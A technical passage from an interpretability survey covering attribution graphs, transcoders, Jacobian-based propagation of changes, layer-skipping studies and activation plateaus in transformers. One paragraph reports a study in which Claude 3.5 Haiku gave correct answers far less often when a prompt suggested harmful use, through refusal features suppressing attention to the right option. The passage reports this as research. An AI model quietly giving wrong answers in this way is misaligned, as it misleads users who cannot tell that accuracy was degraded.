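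In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) applied the same weight to individual attention heads and MLP blocks. They started at the output, kept the incoming edges whose weight exceeded a threshold, and repeated this from each node they reached. They didn't multiply weights along a path, so an edge only had to matter to the node it entered. With a single forward pass, they recovered known circuits such as the one for the Mary-and-John task. In Llama 2, they found that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a word matter for many kinds of prediction.

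This weight is zero for a vector that points against the sum, and it can also be zero for the vector being corrected. Suppose only P and N write in some direction, and their sum is 0.3. P's weight before normalising is max(0, 0.3 − 0.7) = 0, and N's is max(0, 0.3 − 1.0) = 0. Both heads would be missing from the graph, even though P's contribution is more than three times the sum.

### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

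Heads and token positions are hard to interpret as nodes because each has many unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features as nodes instead. Its *attribution graph* describes how an Anthropic model produces one token on one prompt.

The features come from a *transcoder*, a second network that researchers train to reproduce the output of an MLP block from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. In the *cross-layer* version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

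$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

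Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder gives the *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top token matched the 18-layer model's only half the time, partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. It fixes all attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and position as a constant. These constants make its activations and logits match the original exactly, but it may still respond differently once anything changes. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and can depart from it further away.

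With attention and normalisation fixed, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left. A feature's input, before its threshold, is then a sum of terms from earlier nodes, and these terms are the edge weights. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. This derivative covers every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, but no route through another feature. A source with activation 2 and a derivative of 0.5 has an edge weight of 1.0.

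The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits and the errors. An *error node* has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph cannot explain where the error came from.

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each word whose initial is still missing from the acronym. For example, features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right place, and these activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

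### From edges to influence scores

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues score the nodes and discard most of them. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the influence over paths of every length is

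$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The matrix $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, $A^3$ covers paths of three, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops. A node's score is its average influence on the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the logit probabilities from the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero. The paper's text correctly uses the rows of $B$ that belong to the logits.

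A node's score is the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it, where each step follows an incoming edge with probability equal to the edge's weight. The walk ends at either a token embedding or an error node, and the *replacement score* is the chance that it ends at an embedding.

The *completeness score* is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% from embeddings and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score is higher, (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/1.8 = 0.76, because it also counts the steps a path takes before it reaches an error.

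On one prompt about telephone interviews, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Single-layer transcoders need longer chains of features, which have more points where an error can occur.

Pruning keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of total influence. It then ranks the remaining edges by their normalised weight times the score of the node they enter, and keeps the top edges that together account for 98%. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On another acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87.

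### What happens to a corrective edge

Taking absolute values and normalising both change the score of a component that something later corrects. Treat P, N and the logit as a three-node graph, in which P is N's only input:

| Edge weights | P → logit | N → logit | Influence of P | Influence of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Absolute | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Absolute, normalised | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
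| Negatives set to zero, normalised | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The signed net effect of P is 0.3. With absolute values, the path through N adds to P's influence instead of reducing it, which gives 1.7. Normalising turns this into 1.0, since every path to the logit starts at P. The score would still be 1.0 if N cancelled P completely, or if N added 0.7 instead of subtracting it. The normalised score therefore measures P's share of the activity behind the output, not how much the output would change without P.

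Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values in their pseudocode, but mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. This gives P the same score and removes N altogether. Keeping the signs while normalising would not work well either. The edges entering the logit sum to 0.3, so dividing by that sum gives 3.33 and −2.33, and these values would grow without limit as N came closer to cancelling P.

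The pruning rule can then hide the correction. P has 71% of the total influence in this graph, and adding N would exceed the 80% limit, so the published rule drops N and leaves P with an edge of +1.0. Three nodes are too few for a realistic test of pruning, but pruning a larger graph can also remove a correction that is spread over many weak nodes.

The attribution graph itself keeps the signs of its edges. For example, when the model completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, the graph has positive edges from basketball features to "basketball" and negative edges from them to "football". Adding up the signed paths before pruning gives the net effect, but only for changes too small to switch features on or off.

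Corrections can also be missing before anyone computes a score, because the graph leaves out inactive features, including those that another feature has suppressed below their threshold. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features that promote declining to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

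A cross-layer feature can also include a later layer's response. On a prompt asking which country Copenhagen is in, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If N were an MLP block, the same merging could combine P's +1.0 and N's −0.7 into one edge of +0.3. The net effect would be correct, but the graph would not show that one layer had corrected another.

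### Checking the graphs against the model

Because the graph describes a replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. On the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, as in 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

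Some of this agreement is automatic. These experiments hold attention weights fixed, so changing a feature is almost certain to change the next feature as its edge predicts. Agreement at later steps is the real evidence. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of ablating the first was 0.72. The researchers compared only the sizes of the effects, so they didn't test whether one feature helps or opposes another. They also kept MLP outputs fixed for a few layers after each ablation, which limits how much later layers can respond. They name self-correction by initially inactive features as one possible reason for disagreement between the predicted and measured effects.

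The local replacement model matches the original model less closely when all activations are compared. One layer after a change, their responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. To change an answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values instead of just setting them to zero. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism.

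The largest gap in the graph is that it doesn't explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" drives the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the mechanism.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a case where this matters for safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when the prompt suggested the user would do harm with the answer. Harm-detecting features on the key side of attention interacted with a refusal feature on the query side to reduce attention to the correct option. Pushing that refusal feature alone in the negative direction restored accuracy to 93%. A graph with fixed attention would include the result of this interaction but not the interaction itself.

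### Attribution graphs in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs with the open library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Attention remains a common limitation. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automatically labels features in Gemma-2-2B, but it covers only short factual prompts and doesn't account for what determines where the model attends. In the November 2026 post *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal trained separate transcoders for GPT-2's queries and keys, its value vectors, and its MLP blocks, so that features could also explain where the model attends.

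Researchers also wanted to describe a model's connections in general, not just on one prompt. The product of one feature's output vector and another's input vector is a *virtual weight*, which is the same on every prompt. But millions of features share one residual stream, so features that are never active together can still have large virtual weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study these *interference weights*, which are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They score the size of each weight's effect on the output separately from whether it helps, whereas an unsigned influence score combines the two.

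Some researchers doubt that a replacement model is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that most neurons are understandable on their own and that researchers should study the network directly. Studying the network directly would avoid error nodes and the risk that the replacement uses different mechanisms from the original, but it would not settle how to combine positive and negative edges, since a graph of neurons has both.

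Anthropic has moved away from the research programme that produced attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes tools that monitor internal activations more urgent; another is the need to investigate incidents of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both are decisions about where to spend effort, not findings that the graphs are wrong, and investigating an incident still requires working out what drove a model's decision.

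### Networks whose contributions sum exactly

Researchers can also design a network whose contributions are easy to trace, instead of approximating a finished one. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. Its networks use B-cos layers, which multiply the input by a matrix that depends on the input and add no constant, so on any one image the whole network is a product of matrices. At any layer, the logit is an exact sum of signed contributions from the concepts there, with no error nodes. The networks remained competitive on ImageNet, a standard image dataset.

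A correction keeps its sign in such a sum. If P and N were concepts in a network of this kind, the only contribution at P's layer would be P's 0.3. At N's layer, P's signal, carried forward, would contribute +1.0 and N would contribute −0.7. The total would be 0.3 at both layers, although P's own contribution would change from 0.3 to 1.0.

As with integrated gradients, even when the contributions sum exactly, a concept's contribution isn't the effect of removing it. Removing a concept would also change the matrices, and therefore the contributions of the other concepts. Shapley values address the separate problem of dividing credit between parts that interact like this.

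## How a change grows or fades with depth

After an intervention, researchers can measure the size and direction of the difference between the altered run and the normal one at each later layer. Calculus gives a simple rule for how small changes develop, but for large ones, such as skipping a whole layer, researchers have to run the model and measure the difference.

### Small changes and the Jacobian

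Let $\delta_l$ be the difference between the two runs in the residual stream on entering layer $l$. If the difference is small, the layer transforms it almost linearly:

$$\delta_{l+1} \approx J_l\,\delta_l, \qquad J_l = \frac{\partial x_{l+1}}{\partial x_l}.$$

The matrix $J_l$ is the layer's *Jacobian*. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the layer's output changes with one number in its input. Over many layers the Jacobians multiply, so $\delta_L \approx J_{L-1}\cdots J_1J_0\,\delta_0$. This is a first-order approximation, so it becomes unreliable for large changes (Gu, 2026).

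Each layer only adds to the stream, so $J_l = I + R_l$, where $R_l$ is the derivative of what the layer adds. If the layer doesn't respond to a change $\delta_l$, then $R_l\delta_l$ is zero and the change passes through unaltered. If the layer's response points against the change, the two partly cancel. An eigenvector of $R_l$ with a negative eigenvalue is a direction that the layer corrects.

The same layer can stretch some changes and shrink others. A matrix's *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the largest one is the most it can stretch any change. Eigenvalues can give a very different impression. For example, the matrix

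$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, which suggests that changes halve at every layer. A change of (1, 0) does halve. But a change of (0, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), and over five layers with this same Jacobian its size is about 4.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.3. It falls below its original size only at the sixth layer. Mathematicians call a matrix *non-normal* if it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Only a non-normal matrix can amplify a change for a while when all its eigenvalues are below 1 in size.

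Attention can also turn shrinkage into growth. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions with values 10 and 0, so its output is 5. Raising the 10 to 11 raises the output by 0.5 if the attention weights stay fixed. If this also raises that position's attention score by 1, its weight goes from 0.5 to 0.73 and the output rises by 3.0. An attribution graph with fixed attention weights would include only 0.5 of that rise. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, derived the conditions for this switch from shrinkage to growth and found it in pretrained transformers of four architectures.

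### Order and chaos in random networks

Much of the theory concerns untrained networks, because random weights make averages easy to calculate. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied fully connected networks without residual connections. They drew each weight at random with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in the previous layer, and gave each neuron a random constant to add to its input. In a wide network, each layer multiplies the squared size of a small random change, on average, by

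$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the neurons' nonlinear function, $z$ is a standard normal variable, and $q^*$ is the value at which the average squared input to a neuron settles after about four layers. Larger weights stretch changes more, but they also push neurons onto the flat parts of a function such as tanh, where the slope $\phi'$ is small.

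If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered* phase, and any two inputs become more alike with depth. If it is above 1, the network is in the *chaotic* phase, and nearby inputs separate. Over 50 layers, even $\chi_1 = 0.9$ shrinks a change to 7% of its original size, and $\chi_1 = 1.1$ makes it 11 times as large. The inputs eventually stop separating as their correlation approaches a fixed level, typically after about 20 layers. Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos" because a network has only finitely many layers.

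*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that $\chi_1$ also controls training. Each layer multiplies the average squared size of the gradients passing backwards through it by about $\chi_1$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase, the squared difference between two inputs shrinks like $e^{-l/\xi}$, where the depth scale $\xi = -1/\ln\chi_1$ is about 9.5 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.9$. On two standard image datasets, networks learned only if their depth was not much greater than this scale. The scale becomes infinite at $\chi_1 = 1$, so very deep networks of this kind must start near the boundary between the phases. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, removes the boundary because two copies of the same input become different when different neurons are off.

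### What residual connections change

Residual connections make the balance between growth and decay less delicate. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) shows that adding them to a random network slows the growth or decay of a change from exponential to subexponential, often to a power of the depth.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen in a transformer that normalises the input to each block. Leaving aside the learned constants, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is

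$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

It removes the part of a change that points along the stream itself and divides the rest by $\sigma$. If every layer adds a vector of similar size in an unrelated direction, $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to the number of layers, and each layer responds less than the one before. Suppose that layer $l$ multiplies the squared size of a change by $1 + 1/l$. After 80 layers, the squared size has grown by a factor of

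$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{1}\right)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\cdots\left(1+\tfrac{1}{80}\right) = 81,$$

so the change is nine times as large. If every layer had doubled the squared size, as the first one does, the factor would be about $10^{24}$.

### What training changes

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes full Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. It also computes them for an untrained OLMo with random weights. Llama's Jacobians have 4,096 rows and columns, so they follow a change at one token position and omit its effects on other positions.

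The main finding is that training concentrates growth in a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this with the *effective rank*,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values. It equals the number of directions if all of them stretch equally, and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. For Llama's last layer alone it was about 436, but for the product of all 32 layers it was 6.7.

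They conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 directions survive the whole pass, which would limit how many features a model can carry from input to output. But effective rank measures how unequally the directions are stretched, so a low value doesn't imply that any have disappeared. If one direction grew 100-fold and the other 4,095 kept their size, the effective rank would be about 20.

Training accounts for only part of the narrowing. In OLMo before training, the effective rank already fell from about 4,006 for the last layer to 326 for the product of all layers. After training, the effective rank of the full product was 42. Comparing the full product before and after training gives a fall by a factor of eight, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude.

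Non-normality explains much of the narrowing in trained models. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian and kept its eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. It rose by similar factors in the trained versions of the other two models but hardly changed in untrained OLMo. They also found that about 98% of eigenvalues are complex, which means the layers rotate changes as well as stretch them. A random matrix of the same size would have about 99%, so this figure doesn't distinguish trained layers from random ones.

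Growth over several layers also depends on whether the layers stretch the same directions. If two layers each triple one direction and leave the others alone, a change can grow ninefold when the two directions coincide, but at most threefold when they are perpendicular. In the trained models, the overlap between the directions one layer's output favours and those the next layer stretches most was only about what chance would predict. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found a related pattern in two small Pythia models on eight prompts. Training made each layer stretch changes more but made the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned, so the whole pass stretched changes only moderately.

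Two models can perform equally well but transmit changes differently. In a controlled task, Gu trained one network to match only a teacher network's outputs and another to match the teacher's internal states as well. Both reached 99.75% accuracy, but the first reproduced the teacher's internal states with an error of 3.52, compared with 0.06 for the second.

### Measured growth in trained transformers

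In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tracked small random changes to a token's embedding through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. The pattern was the same in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

In the middle layers, the size of the change was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the initial change therefore doubled the later one, as the product of Jacobians predicts. A region that pulls activations back unless a disturbance exceeds some threshold would break this proportionality, so there was no sign of such a region at the sizes tested. Very small changes did not follow this rule because the model's 16-bit arithmetic rounded them.

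Jaca and colleagues also examined attention and the MLP block separately. At every layer, each could stretch a change in at least one direction, and outside the first few layers the MLP block stretched even random changes on average. These measurements leave out the normalisation before each block, which weakens the block's response when the stream is large. Jaca and colleagues interpret the late shrinkage as the model committing to a prediction. That is plausible, but a change can shrink in the stream while its effect on the logits does not, because the logits depend on only some aspects of the stream.

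How a change grows or fades also depends on its direction relative to the stream. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared two kinds of change in the 24-layer Pythia-410M, both of size 5, about 20–30% of the stream's length. One kind rotated the stream in a random direction without changing its length, and the other lengthened or shortened it without changing its direction. The table gives the distance from the normal run at later layers.

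| Layer | After changes of direction | After changes of length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 78.4 | 26.2 |
| 23 | 123.8 | 38.9 |

Vardhan and Teja report 24.8-fold growth for changes of direction and 7.8-fold for changes of length. However, they made a new change at every layer from 8 to 15, so these figures don't measure the growth of a single change. Without amplification, eight changes of size 5 would add up to about 14 if their directions were unrelated and to 40 if they all had the same direction. After the last change, at layer 15, the two kinds grew by similar factors, 3.4 and 3.1.

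Normalisation gives some reason to expect changes in the stream's length to grow less. Doubling the length doesn't change the next block's normalised input, so it affects later blocks only by making new contributions smaller relative to the rest of the stream.

Neither kind of change shrank in the last layers, whereas the changes that Jaca and colleagues studied did. The difference could come from the model, the much larger changes, or changing every token position at once.

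### Skipping a layer

Jacobians are a poor guide to the effect of removing an entire layer, because the change is too large. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the effect directly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the stream at every layer.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but skip layer $s$ by passing that layer's input straight to the next layer. Everything later computes from the altered stream.
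3. For each later layer $l$, compare its contribution $c_l = x_{l+1} - x_l$ in the normal run with its contribution $\bar c_l$ in the altered run. The relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}.$$

4. Take the largest value over all token positions and prompts, and repeat the procedure for every $s$.

The result is a matrix with one number for each pair of layers. A value of 0 means skipping layer $s$ made no difference to what layer $l$ adds, and a value of 1 means the difference was as large as layer $l$'s normal contribution. In the running example, removing head P changes head N's contribution from −0.7 to 0, a relative change of 1. The value would also be 1 if N's contribution changed from 0.7 to 0. The matrix therefore shows which layers depend on which, but not whether the later layer reinforces or corrects the earlier one.

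This procedure measures a *propagated* effect, which includes how the layers between $s$ and $l$ respond to the change. To find the *local* effect, Csordás and colleagues subtracted layer $s$'s contribution from the input to layer $l$ but kept the outputs of the layers between them at their normal values. The propagated and local effects correspond to the total and direct effects of layer $s$ on layer $l$. The paper's formula for the local effect subtracts the whole stream entering layer $s$, but the accompanying text makes clear that only the layer's contribution should be subtracted.

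They also separated effects on the current token from effects on future ones. They chose a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Any effect they measured must therefore have reached later tokens through attention.

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed later contributions much less and, except for a few layers near the top, had almost no effect on future tokens. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that early layers build on each other's outputs, while late layers mostly refine the current prediction independently of one another. Logit lens readings support this, since they begin to approach the final prediction around the halfway point. The local effects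 were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, some far apart.

The layers with the most influence on future tokens were no deeper for difficult mathematics questions than for easy ones, and no deeper for questions that required more steps. If later layers built on intermediate results, we might instead expect harder problems to use more of the network.

The main matrices come from only ten grade-school mathematics problems, and each value is the largest effect found at any token tested. If skipping a layer changes a later contribution by 5% at 999 tokens and by 90% at one, the matrix records 90%. A high value may therefore reflect one unusual token, whereas a low value means that the effect was small at every token tested. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because some layers may matter only rarely. Late layers have a weak influence partly because contributions become much smaller relative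 to the stream around the middle of the model, so skipping a late layer usually removes less of the next layer's input.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the method to protein models, which are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids. They tested 26 models from seven families on 40 protein sequences. Many of these models fill in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one, so they have no "future" tokens. For those models, the researchers hid 15% of the sequence, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where they had not skipped it.

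Late layers again had weak effects on later computation, and in most families this pattern became clearer as models got larger. In the ESM2 family, it was visible at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. In ESM3, however, the weakest effects were in the first half of the network. In ProGen3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the pattern did not strengthen with size. The models that fill in hidden amino acids also had a group of early layers with weak effects, which the ten-problem study of Llama had not found.

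### The size of a change and its effect

A large change in the stream can have a small effect on the output, and a correction can enlarge the change while reducing its effect. Suppose P and N write in perpendicular directions, and the logit is the sum of the stream's two entries. Removing P changes the stream by (−1, 0). N's negative contribution then shrinks by 0.7, so the total change becomes (−1, +0.7). The size of the change grows from 1 to 1.22, but its effect on the logit shrinks from −1 to −0.3.

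In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in trained models. They studied *attention sinks*, which are positions, usually the first token, that attract much of the attention even when they are irrelevant to the prediction. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, they altered the stream after layer 10 by 2.5% of its size and measured attention to the first token in layers 11, 13 and 15. Sink strength differed by 0.056 between opposite versions of the edit, with the same sign on all 30 test prompts. For random edits of equal size, the difference usually fell between −0.055 and +0.055, so size alone did not determine the strength or sign of the effect.

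Yang and Song then made the edit one or two layers earlier and compared what reached layer 10 with the direct edit there:

| Where they made the edit | Size on reaching layer 10 | Cosine similarity to the direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Layer 9 | about 3.0% | about 0.81 |
| Layer 8 | about 3.5% | about 0.65 |

The earlier edits arrived larger than the direct one, yet their effect on attention in layer 11 collapsed or changed sign. They also kept 96–100% of the property Yang and Song set out to change, the pattern of singular values across all the tokens' states. In Qwen2.5, an edit made one layer early also arrived slightly larger than the direct edit (2.84% against 2.51%), but it kept only 24% of that property and had a cosine similarity of 0.18. Yang and Song did not test the propagated edits separately against random ones, so their explanation of why the effect changed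 is less certain than the direct edit's effect.

A change can have a fairly high cosine similarity to the direct edit and still have the opposite effect. As in attribution patching, the effect of a small change is its dot product with the gradient. If the gradient is (0.6, −0.8), a direct edit of (2.5, 0) has an effect of 1.5. A change of size 3.0 with a similarity of 0.81 to the direct edit could be (2.43, 1.76), which has an effect of only 0.05. A change of size 3.5 with a similarity of 0.65 could be (2.28, 2.66), which has an effect of −0.76.

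In Vardhan and Teja's experiment, which kind of change did more damage depended on the output measure. Changes of direction with size 5 raised Pythia-410M's prediction loss by 3.76, compared with 0.70 for changes of length. But when the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, changes of length reduced accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and changes of direction by only 1.6. In TinyLlama, unlike Pythia, small changes of length raised loss about five times as much as changes of direction. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation is responsible, since Pythia uses LayerNorm and TinyLlama uses RMSNorm. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish this, and both types of normalisation largely remove differences in length from a block's input.

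When a model generates text, a change can have no visible effect for many tokens and then a large one. Jaca and colleagues slightly altered the embeddings of a prompt and had the model always choose the most likely next token. In about 90% of cases, the altered and normal runs produced the same text for a while, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Eventually the runs chose different tokens, and the texts quickly diverged. Attention had carried the change forward from the prompt. When they restricted attention to a medium-sized window of recent tokens, the altered prompt dropped out of the window while the texts were still identical, and the texts never diverged.

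## Return to normal after a disturbance

A disturbance that survives to the last layer may still leave the output almost unchanged. Several researchers have proposed that this happens because later layers pull disturbed activations back towards the states that ordinary text produces, all within a single forward pass. A model can also recover over many tokens, as when its text drifts off topic and then returns. That kind of recovery needs separate evidence, because the model also processes the text it has already written.

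### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated GPT-2 small's residual stream in random directions near the start of the network, keeping its length constant. When the starting point came from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, where the rotated vector differs from the original by 68% of its length (2 sin 20°). They call this flat region an *activation plateau*, and found none when they started from a random vector. They acknowledge that this may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unnatural inputs.

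In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts that differ only in their last word. They replaced the residual stream after the first layer with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final state moved from its value for $A$. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the final state barely changed at first, changed sharply near the middle, and then barely changed again. With two similar endings, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the stream contains *stable regions*, within which the output changes little, and that similar prompts tend to share one.

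They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Training therefore produces the plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

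Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer further flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them, so the number of layers between the edit and the measurement mattered most. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, whereas holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm still had plateaus. The MLP blocks' Jacobians were largest at the boundaries, where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output.

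A one-dimensional example shows how many weak corrections can add up to a sharp boundary. Suppose that ordinary text only ever produces the values 1 and −1, and that every layer computes

$$x \;\to\; x + 0.5\,(x - x^3).$$

The layer leaves 1 and −1 unchanged. It moves a disturbed value of 0.8 to 0.944, and the next layer moves that to 0.995. Small values of opposite sign move apart. After six layers, 0.2 becomes 0.995 and −0.2 becomes −0.995. The points 1 and −1 are *attractors*, and the values that converge to an attractor form its *basin*.

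### Why overlapping features might require correction

The plateau experiments began as a test of a theory about superposition. Because the directions of superposed features overlap, each active feature produces a small false reading of many others. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a network also computes with such features, for instance by detecting which pairs occur together.

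A single layer can, with a small error, compute on more features than it has neurons, but over many layers the error may grow exponentially. If each layer tripled an initial error of 0.01, the error would reach 2.43 after five layers, more than the difference between an absent feature (0) and a present one (1). Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each computing layer to reduce the errors in the feature readings. They prove that a network built this way can carry out very deep computations on more features than it has neurons in a layer, for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

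The proof shows that correction layers work in networks without attention or residual connections, where features are either present or absent and only a few are present at a time. It does not show that trained models contain such layers. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that networks trained on such tasks need not use the mechanisms of these theoretical constructions. Hänni and colleagues call plateaus "weak evidence" of error correction. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's post also objected that any model that behaves correctly would have plateaus, even without superposition, since correct behaviour rarely depends on small variations in the input.

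The theory does make a more specific prediction. Correction should remove noise but leave real features alone, so a model should respond more readily to a change along one feature than to an equally large mixture of several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. For two directions, they measured how far they had to rotate an early activation before the second-to-last layer changed by more than a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of the two and fitted the results to

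$$\left(\frac{s_1}{t_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{t_2}\right)^p = 1,$$

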